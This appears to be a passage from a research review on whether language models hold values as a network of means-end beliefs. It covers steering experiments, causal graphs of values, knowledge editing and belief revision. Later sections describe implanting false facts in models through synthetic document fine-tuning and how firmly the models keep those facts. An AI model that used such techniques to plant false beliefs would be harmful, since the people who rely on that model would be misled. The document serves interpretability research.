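An intervention gave clearer evidence that moral information was interfering. While Qwen 2.5 7B rated prices, the researchers flipped the moral part of its activations at a middle layer, so that a positive score became an equally negative one. Its ratings' correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, while its ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, stayed the same. Oddly, removing the moral part had no reliable effect, though one might expect removal to correct a bias and flipping only to reverse it. The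 model may store moral information in several places, in which case the flipped part would cancel what remained elsewhere. In support of this, the model's moral ratings still correlated with human ratings at 0.68 after the flip, down from 0.92.

The separating test could be misled by a text that lowers the model's rating of knowledge merely by disparaging it. These results suggest an easy control: checking whether the model's ratings of the grammar or price of things mentioned alongside knowledge also fall. If they did, conflation would be a more likely cause than a changed belief.

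### Values expressed with and without a prompt

Many of the consistency studies told a model which value to hold and then measured the result. Han and colleagues tested whether models express these prompted values through the same mechanisms as the values they express unprompted. They took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and had models answer each one twice, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt such as "You value Stimulation". Another model sorted the answers into those that expressed a given value and those that didn't. For each of Schwartz's ten basic values, the researchers then took the difference between the two groups' average activations, which gave one direction for unprompted answers and one for prompted answers.

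The two directions for each value only partly overlapped. To see what each contributed, the researchers subtracted from each direction the part that pointed along the other, then steered Qwen 2.5 7B with what was left. The table shows how much the steered value's score rose on average across ten values and five languages.

| Direction added | Rise on a questionnaire (6-point scale) | Rise in free-form answers (scale of 0 to 10) |
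|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

Without the overlap, the prompted direction kept nearly three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire, and the unprompted direction kept about a quarter. In free-form answers, each kept about half. The prompted direction is therefore stronger mainly when the model has to pick from a fixed list of answers.

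Obedience is a plausible reason. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one for each value and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering along their average made models follow instructions more closely even on tasks unrelated to values, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender. The method almost inevitably captures some compliance, because in the prompted condition the answers that expressed the value had followed the instruction and the others had not. Prompting a model with a named value therefore partly measures obedience, a common cause that can increase the expression of any of the ten values.

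The part that the prompted and unprompted directions share looks more like a stored value. Unlike the differences between them, the shared directions for the ten values fall into roughly the order of the Schwartz circle. That order doesn't show which values serve other values.

The neurons specific to unprompted values come closest to suggesting that models link means to ends. Those for achievement respond to personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even in passages that never mention achievement. Effort is a means to achievement, so a network of linked beliefs could produce this pattern. But effort and achievement also often appear together in text such as biographies and job applications, and Han and colleagues describe these neurons as responding to cues that co-occur with the value. Nobody tested whether the neurons would respond less to effort when it achieves nothing.

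### How to find a means-end belief inside a model

The directions found in these four studies represent values, kinds of goodness, or relevance to a value. None of the studies located a means-end belief inside a model or showed that a value judgment draws on one. To do both, a study would need a direction for the link between a means and an end, and a way to change that link without changing anything else.

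Researchers could start with descriptions of workplaces where knowledge affects success to different degrees, such as one that promotes people by examination, another by seniority and a third by lottery. They would train a probe to predict from the model's activations how much knowledge affects success in each workplace. The descriptions should include workplaces where knowledgeable people succeed only because they come from rich families, and others where everyone succeeds, so that the probe can't rely on knowledge and success appearing together. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity, the probe should also work on pairs that weren't in its training data, such as exercise and health.

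The researchers would also need to measure separately how much the model values knowledge and how much it values success, and check both measurements against its choices. Measuring whether knowledge or success is relevant would not be enough, as the story of the dishonest critic shows, and neither would measuring general pleasantness.

Next, researchers would weaken the model's internal link between knowledge and success while it judges how good knowledge is, and check that its rating of knowledge falls but its rating of success does not. Persuading the model with a text could lower the rating of knowledge through disparaging wording, whereas this method leaves the prompt unchanged. The link's direction may overlap with others, however, so researchers should also check that the ratings of friendship, grammar and animal sizes do not change.

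A stricter test would change the link and the value of success together. Instrumental value is a product of two factors, so the effect of one should depend on the other. With the figures used earlier, these are the predicted values of knowledge:

| | Success valued at 10 | Success valued at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Link intact (0.7 with knowledge, 0.3 without) | 6 | 4 |
| Link removed (0.3 either way) | 2 | 2 |

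Halving the value of success lowers the rating of knowledge by 2 points when the link is intact and does not change it when the link is gone. If the effect came from overlap between the directions for success and knowledge, the rating would fall by the same amount in both rows, because overlap adds a share of one score to the other, as in the grammar example.

Finally, the researchers would trace the path from the belief to the value. They could run the model on the workplace with examinations, copy the activations that carry the link into a run on the workplace with the lottery, and see whether the rating of knowledge rises. They would then repeat this while holding fixed the later neurons through which the link seems to affect the judgment. If the rating no longer rose, those neurons would be part of the path.

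The experiment could fail even if the network account were true. It tests for a belief in the activations, where a description of a workplace would put it. But a general belief that knowledge leads to success might be stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and never appear in the activations when someone simply asks whether knowledge is good. To test that belief, researchers would have to change the weights, for example by training the model further on documents that deny that knowledge leads to success.

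## Whether steering one value moves others

If a model values knowledge partly as a means to success, steering it to care more about success should also make it care more about knowledge. With the figures used earlier, raising the value of success from 10 to 15 would raise the value of knowledge from 6 to 8, because knowledge adds 0.4 to the chance of success. Steering the model to like knowledge more for its own sake should leave the value of success at 10.

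Steering usually changes more than its target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares 990 measurements before and after steering, all of things the steering did not target, and only 132 stayed the same. It is hard to tell whether a second value changed because it depends on the first or because the steering affected both.

### A causal graph of 17 values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to predict these side effects with a causal graph. They studied two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, on 17 scales from psychological questionnaires. The scales included achievement, empathy, and religious and aesthetic values. A few don't measure values in the usual sense. Anxiety disorder is a condition, and social cynicism is closer to a belief about how people behave.

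The models answered questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?" by writing a short thought and then yes or no. An answer scored +1 if it favoured the value, −1 if it went against it, and 0 if it was unsure. A model's score for a value was its average over the questions about that value.

The researchers varied these scores in two ways. They gave the model either an empty role or one of 100 roles with a name, gender, job and personality type, such as an energy manager called Molly Lopez. They also took 25 sparse autoencoder features that were strongly active on the words "your values" in the prompt and increased them 100-fold, one at a time. Combining every role with every feature gave 2,525 sets of 17 scores.

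The features did not correspond neatly to single values. In one example, turning up a feature reversed a model's answers about achievement. Its answers no longer supported continuing until everything was perfect, and they now supported hanging around doing nothing. Even within a single value, about one in five changed answers went against the general trend.

### How the Peter-Clark algorithm draws arrows

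Kang and colleagues fed the scores to the Peter-Clark algorithm, which infers causes from correlations. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that the algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between any two that are statistically independent. It then checks whether the remaining pairs become independent when it holds one other variable fixed, then two, and so on.

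Suppose curiosity affects knowledge, knowledge affects success, and there are no other connections. Scores for curiosity and success would rise and fall together. But among runs with the same knowledge score, curiosity would no longer predict success, so the algorithm would remove the link between them and keep the other two.

The direction of the links is harder to find. Knowledge could affect both curiosity and success, or success could affect knowledge, which in turn affects curiosity. Tests of independence can't distinguish these cases, so the algorithm leaves the links without arrows.

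The algorithm can find a direction when two independent causes share an effect. Suppose talent and luck are unrelated, and both lead to success. Among equally successful people, the less talented must have been luckier, so talent and luck are related within that group. Only arrows from both causes into success produce this pattern. The algorithm draws those arrows first, then orients as many other links as it can without creating a loop or a new pattern of this kind.

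### How well the graph predicted changes

Kang and colleagues tested the graphs on 25 new roles and on questions they had held back. For each value, they found the roles or features that changed its score from a baseline. They then counted how often the values downstream of it in the graph (the ones its arrows lead to) also changed, and how often all the others did. If the graph is useful, the downstream values should change much more often.

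For comparison, GPT-4o drew a causal graph of the same 17 values, guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense. The table shows the results.

| Model and method | Downstream values that changed (%) | Other values that changed (%) | Gap (points) | Gap for GPT-4o's graph (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 69 | 56 | 13 | −9 |
| Gemma 2B, features | 57 | 51 | 6 | −10 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 57 | 47 | 10 | −5 |
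| Llama 3 8B, features | 74 | 46 | 28 | −6 |

The graphs contain some information, but in three of the four cases the gap is small. About half of the values that should have stayed the same changed. Kang and colleagues explain this by noting that a role or feature can affect several values directly. They suggest that some expected changes did not appear because other influences cancelled them or the effect weakened along a chain of arrows.

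The 28-point gap for Llama's features is the most impressive result, but it rests on few cases. Each feature changed only 4.2 of Llama's 17 values on average, so about six of the 25 features changed a typical value. The test reused the same features on new questions, so it shows that their effects carry over to other questions. It doesn't show whether the graph can predict what a new feature would do.

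Roles had broader effects than features, changing an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. The Gemma average seems inconsistent with the table, because 14.6 out of 17 is 86%, and both of the table's rates for Gemma's roles are lower. The average and the rates may come from different sets of questions.

GPT-4o's graph predicted the changes poorly, since the values it marked as downstream changed less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human ones, but they compared them with GPT-4o's guess about human values rather than with measurements of people. They also prompted GPT-4o to include as many relevant causal links as possible, and one example in the prompt contradicted itself. The arrow ran from social cynicism to social complexity, but the explanation beside it was that people become cynical because they see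 society as complex.

Gemma and Llama also drew graphs, which again did worse than the algorithm's. The researchers used the same prompt as for GPT-4o, which asked about human values, so the worse results may not mean that the models don't know how their own values are connected.

### Whether the arrows show causes

The Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the variables. If an unmeasured factor affects two variables, they remain correlated whatever other variables are held fixed, so the algorithm mistakenly links them. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) adds that hidden common causes can also give the algorithm conflicting evidence about the direction of a causal link.

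A role prompt is this kind of factor. A model playing a hospital chaplain will probably express more religious feeling, empathy and understanding, even if it holds none of these for the sake of another. The algorithm received the 17 scores but not the roles or features that produced them, so it could draw an arrow from religious values to empathy just because some roles raise both.

Kang and colleagues chose the roles, so they could have reduced this problem by including each role's job and personality type as variables. They could also have used Fast Causal Inference, a related algorithm that Averin and colleagues describe. It allows for hidden common causes and marks the links whose direction it cannot determine, but it needs more computation.

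The 2,525 sets of scores also violate the assumption that they are independent, because each role appears in 25 of them and each feature in 101. Treating them as separate cases makes weak links look more certain than they are.

Testing on new roles doesn't solve the problem, because the test only checks whether roles that change value A also change value B. It never changes one value by itself. Suppose that, out of 25 roles, 10 change A, 20 change B, and 8 change both. B changes under 80% of the roles that change A, but also under 80% of all the roles, so A and B are unrelated. An arrow from A to B would still score 80%, while an arrow from B to A would score only 40%. A graph can therefore score well just by placing easily changed values downstream.

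There is good evidence that steering changes some behaviours much more easily than others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models, including concision, initiative and admitting uncertainty. They steered each model towards about 50 of these behaviours in turn. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the measured behaviour and much less on the steered one.

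A single scale, from elaborate answers to terse ones, also accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects. When the models wrote without steering, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10%, so steering made many behaviours move together that normally vary more independently. These were behaviours rather than values, but anyone who infers values from written answers could easily mistake this kind of shift for a connection between values. About half of the significant effects, however, stayed much the same after the researchers removed this scale.

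Ong and colleagues also found that the effect of steering one behaviour on another poorly predicts the reverse effect. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer that begins with doubt tends to end early. This explanation doesn't require the model to believe that either behaviour causes the other.

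The cosine similarity of two steering vectors cannot predict such results, because it is the same in both directions. In this study, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A better method estimated how a push at one layer would carry through to a later layer, where a probe measured the other behaviour. For the effects it predicted to be strongest, this method was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

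How the later layers process the two vectors could therefore produce a one-way effect even if the model holds no means-end belief. Unequal ranges could do the same, as in the earlier example of morality and grammar.

### Steering around the Schwartz circle

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) corrected for values that are easy to change. They studied 20 values from an extended version of the Schwartz circle. Their dataset contained about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one that was neutral about it. Most of the questions came from arguments that human annotators had labelled with the values behind them.

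The researchers compared seven steering methods. Four calculate a change from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three look for a change that makes the desired output more likely. For each method, the researchers averaged the change it made to the activations when steering towards each value, which gave 20 directions, one for each value. They subtracted the average of all 20 to remove what they had in common, then measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

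On an ideal circle with 20 evenly spaced values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart. The expected similarity of two values *k* steps apart is

$$T_k = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's similarities and this pattern, and how much more often the model chose answers that expressed the steered value. The first four methods use differences between activations.

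| Method | Match with circle, Qwen3.5 9B | Match after instruction tuning | Gain in steered value, Qwen (points) | Match with circle, Llama 3.1 8B | Gain in steered value, Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
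| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |

The best match, 0.51, is clear but far from perfect. Abootorabi and colleagues note that even human questionnaires reproduce the circle only approximately. Without any steering, the similarities between Qwen's ordinary activations correlated with the circle at 0.22, so the better methods bring out a pattern that is already partly visible.

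In Qwen, OPT raised the steered value about as much as SphericalSteer did, but its directions barely followed the circle. So a vector can change a value without reflecting how the model relates that value to others. The researchers suggest that methods like OPT find shortcuts to the desired answer. The contrast is much weaker in Llama, where the three methods that followed the circle best also steered the target value far more strongly than the others.

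### The transfer between values

Similar directions need not have similar effects, so the researchers also measured effects on behaviour. They steered towards each value and tested the model on questions about every other value. The results form a table of 20 rows and 20 columns, with 380 entries for pairs of different values. They then adjusted each entry to allow for values that are generally powerful to steer and values that are generally easy to change:

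$$T_{\text{adjusted}}(a,b) = T(a,b) - \text{average of row } a - \text{average of column } b + \text{overall average}$$

Suppose steering towards security raises tradition by 8 points. If steering towards security raises values by 5 points on average, tradition rises by 4 on average across all types of steering, and the average rise across all values and types of steering is 3, then the expected rise in tradition is 5 + 4 − 3 = 6. Subtracting this from the observed 8 leaves an adjusted rise of 2. This correction removes the flaw in Kang and colleagues' test, where a value that changes under most roles appears to be affected by all the others.

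With the methods based on activation differences, the adjusted effects tended to fall with distance around the circle. The researchers scored this pattern on a scale where 1 means the average effect falls at every step. In Qwen, the activation-difference methods scored 0.33 to 0.83, and the other three methods scored 0.08 to 0.20. In Llama, the activation-difference methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the other three scored below zero.

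Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but the adjusted figures support only the weaker claim that compatible values ended up higher than expected and opposing ones lower. If steering towards security raised hedonism by 4 points when the expected rise was 6, the adjusted figure would be −2, even though hedonism had risen. The adjustment helps identify which pairs of values have a special connection, but testing the network account also requires the raw figures, because that account predicts that steering a means should leave its end unchanged, not that the end should rise by less than average.

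The study also argues that how closely a method matches the circle predicts this transfer better than how strongly it shifts the steered value. The correlations with the main measure of transfer were 0.84 and 0.78, but they come from only 14 combinations of method and model, so the difference could easily be chance. Stronger steering may account for much of the transfer.

### What the fading of the circle means

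Instruction tuning weakened the match with the circle under every method tested on Qwen. Larger models matched it better. Under CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 for the largest. A natural interpretation is that models learn the human pattern from text and that later training partly overwrites it.

That interpretation doesn't explain what replaces the pattern. Instruction tuning might add many separate corrections, which would fit the separate-preferences account. It might strengthen one character whose values differ from those of people in general. Or it might reorganise the model's values around a few goals, such as the welfare of users, creating a network that doesn't resemble the human circle. The model's values could therefore match the circle less closely and still be just as structured. The transfer results don't help decide between these possibilities,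 because they come from models before instruction tuning.

Overlapping labels may explain part of the original match. Many arguments in the dataset had more than one value label, so an argument about crime might help define both personal and societal security. Vectors built from such arguments would be similar even if a model treated the two values separately. Abootorabi and colleagues built a new dataset, choosing examples with a single label wherever possible, and about half of its examples had only one. With this dataset, the correlation in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA.

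The correlation for Qwen's unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. The researchers take this as a sign that the change partly reflects the different mix of examples. But overlapping labels would raise the correlation for unsteered activations too, so this fall doesn't rule out overlapping labels as an explanation. Some of the structure clearly survives. It also survived when the researchers paraphrased every question and answer, so particular wording is not the main cause.

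### Why the circle cannot reveal means and ends

Neighbouring values on the circle share a motivation, but a value held as a means can sit far from the end it serves. A parent might want money mainly to look after her children, so that the more she cares about them, the more she values money. But power over resources lies opposite benevolence on the circle, so steering a model towards caring for others should make it value wealth less. A model that reasoned like this parent would match the circle less well because of its belief that money helps it care for others.

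The transfer scores also don't account for direction. They compare each effect with the distance between two values, which is the same both ways, so swapping every effect of A on B with the effect of B on A would not change the scores. The full table includes both directions, so a researcher could search it for pairs whose effects don't match the distance between them. The most interesting would be distant pairs in which one value is a means to the other, and steering the end raises the means but steering the means does not change the end.

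If the effect ran only one way, a researcher would still need to test whether a belief explains it. They could steer the model towards care for one's family twice, once normally and once after telling it that the state provides everything families need. If steering made the model value wealth more only in the first case, a good explanation would be that the model believes wealth is a means of caring for one's family. The two values' positions on the circle could not explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

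Other studies have found that steering one value can shift others, or that models respond asymmetrically, but they did not test for means-end beliefs. Yu and colleagues found that steering some models along moral-foundation directions also shifted their answers to a Schwartz questionnaire in ways that fit the theory. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to express values at particular strengths, sometimes several values at once, and found clear asymmetries in how the models responded. Such asymmetries have simpler explanations than a means-end belief, since some values may just be easier for a model to express than others.

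### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering that works on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect in many cases. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and attitudes. On average, the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely for about a third of questions. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

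Steering vectors worked best when the activation differences between contrasting answers pointed in a similar direction. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable when no single straight direction captures the behaviour well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines individual failures. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the task, the prompt's activations already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper suggests this happened because the model was not representing the concept in that prompt.

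These failures could hide a real dependence. Suppose a vector raises the value of success by 3 points on two thirds of prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest, for an average rise of 1. If knowledge adds 0.4 to the chance of success, its value should rise by an average of only 0.4, which a study could easily miss. Comparing the two values prompt by prompt would be more informative, because the value of knowledge should move 1.2 points in the same direction as the value of success on each prompt. If the value of knowledge rose even where the value of success fell, the vector was probably acting on knowledge directly.

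Researchers can also steer the same behaviour with very different vectors. Braun and colleagues made vectors from the same examples using seven prompt formats. The vectors performed about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this is possible. For small changes, the effect of a vector *v* on the scores that a model gives to possible next words is approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a table of how sensitive each score is to each activation. Some changes to the activations have no effect on the scores. If *u* is one of them, then

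$$J(v+u) = Jv + Ju = Jv$$

Adding any amount of *u* therefore gives a new vector with the same effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers made two sentiment vectors by different methods. The vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but text generated with each scored about the same for sentiment. The similar scores are limited evidence, because two vectors that hardly affected sentiment would also score about the same. The algebra still shows that a successful vector need not be the one the model uses to represent a value.

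The more serious problem for a study of how values are connected would be two vectors that affect the target equally but have different side effects. CAA and OPT come close to this in Qwen. They raised the steered value by 11.7 and 9.6 points, but only CAA's effects clearly followed the circle. So if a researcher steers a model towards success with one vector and the model also values knowledge more, the link could come from the vector rather than from the model's values.

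As a control, Ong and colleagues steered with random vectors. These changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction does not explain the side effects. A stronger check would use vectors made by several methods to steer the model towards valuing success. If all of them also made the model value knowledge more, but none did once the model believed that knowledge has no effect on success, the choice of vector could not explain the result.

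## Whether changing one factual belief changes others

A model can fail the separating test just because training hardly changed its belief. For example, it might learn to say that knowledge has no effect on success but still expect well-read job applicants to do better than ignorant ones. If its rating of knowledge then stayed the same, that would be little evidence about how it holds its values.

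A change can also spread too far. If the training also leaves the model unsure of the capital of France, a lower rating of knowledge may be part of the same damage. A usable method has to change the beliefs that follow from the new one and leave the rest unchanged. It makes sense to test this on facts before values, because factual questions more often have a right answer.

### Belief graphs

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues introduced the *belief graph*, which maps how beliefs affect one another. They trained a model that labels claims as true or false until it reversed its answer to one claim. Then they recorded which of its other answers had changed, and repeated the process for every other claim. In the graph, an arrow from claim A to claim B means that reversing the answer to A also changed the answer to B.

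If reasons connected the model's beliefs, the arrows should follow those reasons. For instance, reversing "a viper is a vertebrate" should affect "a viper has a brain". The graph for 10,444 general claims had 1.88 million arrows, about 1.7% of all possible ones. The graph for 8,642 claims from a dataset built around such implications had 9.71 million, or 13%. The researchers inspected parts of the graphs and could see no reason why some beliefs were connected and others were not. Even where changing A changed B and changing B changed C, changing A often did not change C. It changed C 67% of the time among the general claims and only 24% among the claims from the implication dataset.

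These models had about 100 million parameters, which was small even for 2021, and they had few stable beliefs to connect. On one set of questions about people, they gave the same answer to two wordings of a question only 26% of the time. Correcting one fact about a person, such as an award, changed the answer to a logically unrelated question about the same person, such as where they studied, more than half the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about current models. They do show that changing one belief can change another that is logically unrelated, so if changing a belief also changed a value, researchers would need to check whether the two were logically related.

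### Ripple effects

If a model learns that Leonardo DiCaprio has become a Syrian citizen, it should also change its answer about his country's currency. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called such further changes *ripple effects* and introduced a benchmark to measure them. Prominent methods for editing facts in a model's weights often failed to produce these changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. The models were evidently better at working out the consequences of a fact they had just read than of one edited into their weights.

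According to Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, while success rates for ripple effects struggle to exceed 50%. They looked for something that would predict which edits spread, and found it in the model's *gradients*. The gradient for an answer lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the answer's probability. Their measure is the cosine similarity of the gradients for two facts *x* and *y*, each with a question *q* and an answer *a*:

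$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x|q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y|q_y)\big)$$

Its correlation with successful ripple effects was as high as 0.85. A little calculus suggests why. If training moves the weights a small distance *η* along the gradient for *x*, the probability of *y* changes by about

$$\Delta P(y) \approx \eta\ \nabla_\theta P(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P(y)$$

An edit therefore tends to spread to whatever depends on the same weights in the same way, whether or not it follows logically.

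The failures fit this explanation. After the edit about DiCaprio, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. Some models answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. A bilingual model that learned a fact in Chinese or English usually failed to give it in the other language, and the gradients for the two versions had almost no similarity. Qin and colleagues note that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause. For facts that an edit should have left alone, gradient similarity did not predict the outcome.

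Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, predicted the side effects of editing a fact better by comparing activations at a single middle layer than by comparing gradients. They tested 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, using five editing methods. The similarity of the two facts' activations correlated with the size of the side effect at 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for the similarity of their gradients. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations. They measured how much the model's output changed, not whether it changed correctly.

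This affects the choice of control in a study of values. Friendship may be too easy a control for the separating test if its activations are far from those for knowledge and success. A fairer control would be a value unrelated to success whose activations are as close to those for the edited belief as the activations for knowledge are.

### Why correct belief revision is hard to define

Testing whether an edit to one belief correctly changes related beliefs requires knowing what the correct changes are, and for many edits nobody does. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems of this kind. If an edit makes a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, the model could treat both as American, both as Canadian, or both as citizens of another country. An edit adding that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should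 change the probability the model assigns to the animal being venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much. After an edit adding that the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear what the model should say the Apollo astronauts brought back.

The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Seeing a green apple is strong evidence that all ravens are black for someone who has seen every other object in the world and knows that every raven among them was black, but it is almost no evidence for someone with a billion objects left to see. A researcher would therefore need to know a model's other beliefs to judge whether it has revised its beliefs sensibly.

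Hase and colleagues also doubt that editing triggers any process of belief revision. A model learns from a fixed body of text and a fixed set of human ratings, and neither requires it to update its beliefs as the world changes. There is therefore no obvious reason why a few more steps of training on "Beyoncé's latest album is" would make the model reconsider everything connected with Beyoncé.

To get an exact answer key, they built an artificial world with 100,000 facts about people and places, in which some facts make others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, then edited single facts and compared its answers with those of an ideal reasoner. That reasoner calculates the probability of an occupation by averaging over the schools a person may have attended:

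$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation}|\text{school})\, P(\text{school})$$

Suppose 80% of the graduates of one school are architects. A reasoner who becomes certain that Arthur Green went there puts the chance that he is an architect at 80%. An instrumental value should respond to a change in probabilities in much the same way.

Every edit succeeded, and facts about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed a second fact about the same person, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, it learned that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University but did not infer that this made her more likely, in this world, to be a politician than a Hollywood producer. If a value had depended on her occupation, editing her education would not have changed that value. Hase and colleagues note that a larger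 model might do better, because theirs had memorised its facts without learning even what "and" and "not" mean.

### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning gives a model much of the context around a new claim, whereas an edit to a single sentence leaves the model to infer all of it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time.

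The researchers began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them in full and revised them.

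The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. Each generated document began with a marker that the model read but was not trained to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the model mentioned the fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. Because the documents were varied, the fact carried over to new questions better than it did after training on paraphrases of the description.

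This thoroughness makes it harder to study how beliefs spread. If the description includes a consequence, some documents will probably state it, and a model that later asserts the consequence may have learned it directly from them rather than inferred it. A cleaner test would fix a list of consequences in advance and delete every document that mentions one.

### How deeply models hold implanted facts

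Slocum and colleagues compared this method with system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the weights associated with a fact. For the prompt comparison, they used the best of 20 system prompts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to be as convincing as possible. They tested 24 false facts, ranging from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science.

They first checked whether each fact carried over to related tasks. After implanting the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers left out those that did not clearly fit either the true or the false fact. Both the prompt and the documents usually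 produced answers that fitted the false fact, except for some of the most implausible facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. An implanted belief about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Prompted models and models trained on documents differed more when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it, and many argued back. In a separate test with Qwen3 32B, letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), made almost no difference.

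This persistence is strong evidence that the training taught more than a phrase, but weaker evidence that the new belief is well connected to the old ones. A model that linked its beliefs by reasons should detect that 450°F conflicts with most of its training text about cakes. In one case Qwen identified 350°F as the common advice but still selected 450°F.

Models also treated some implanted facts as true in one task and false in another. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model that genuinely believed the law should have treated it as true in both tasks.

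Ordinary truth probes on the model's internal activations classified most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. But prompted models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so a probe's result alone cannot establish belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false, but missed all the invented events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set shortly before.

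A model may represent a false fact differently without disbelieving it. For instance, the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected traces of that difference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that implanting a belief doesn't remove the usual problems of measuring beliefs, because the model may still be playing a role or responding to the context.

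### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

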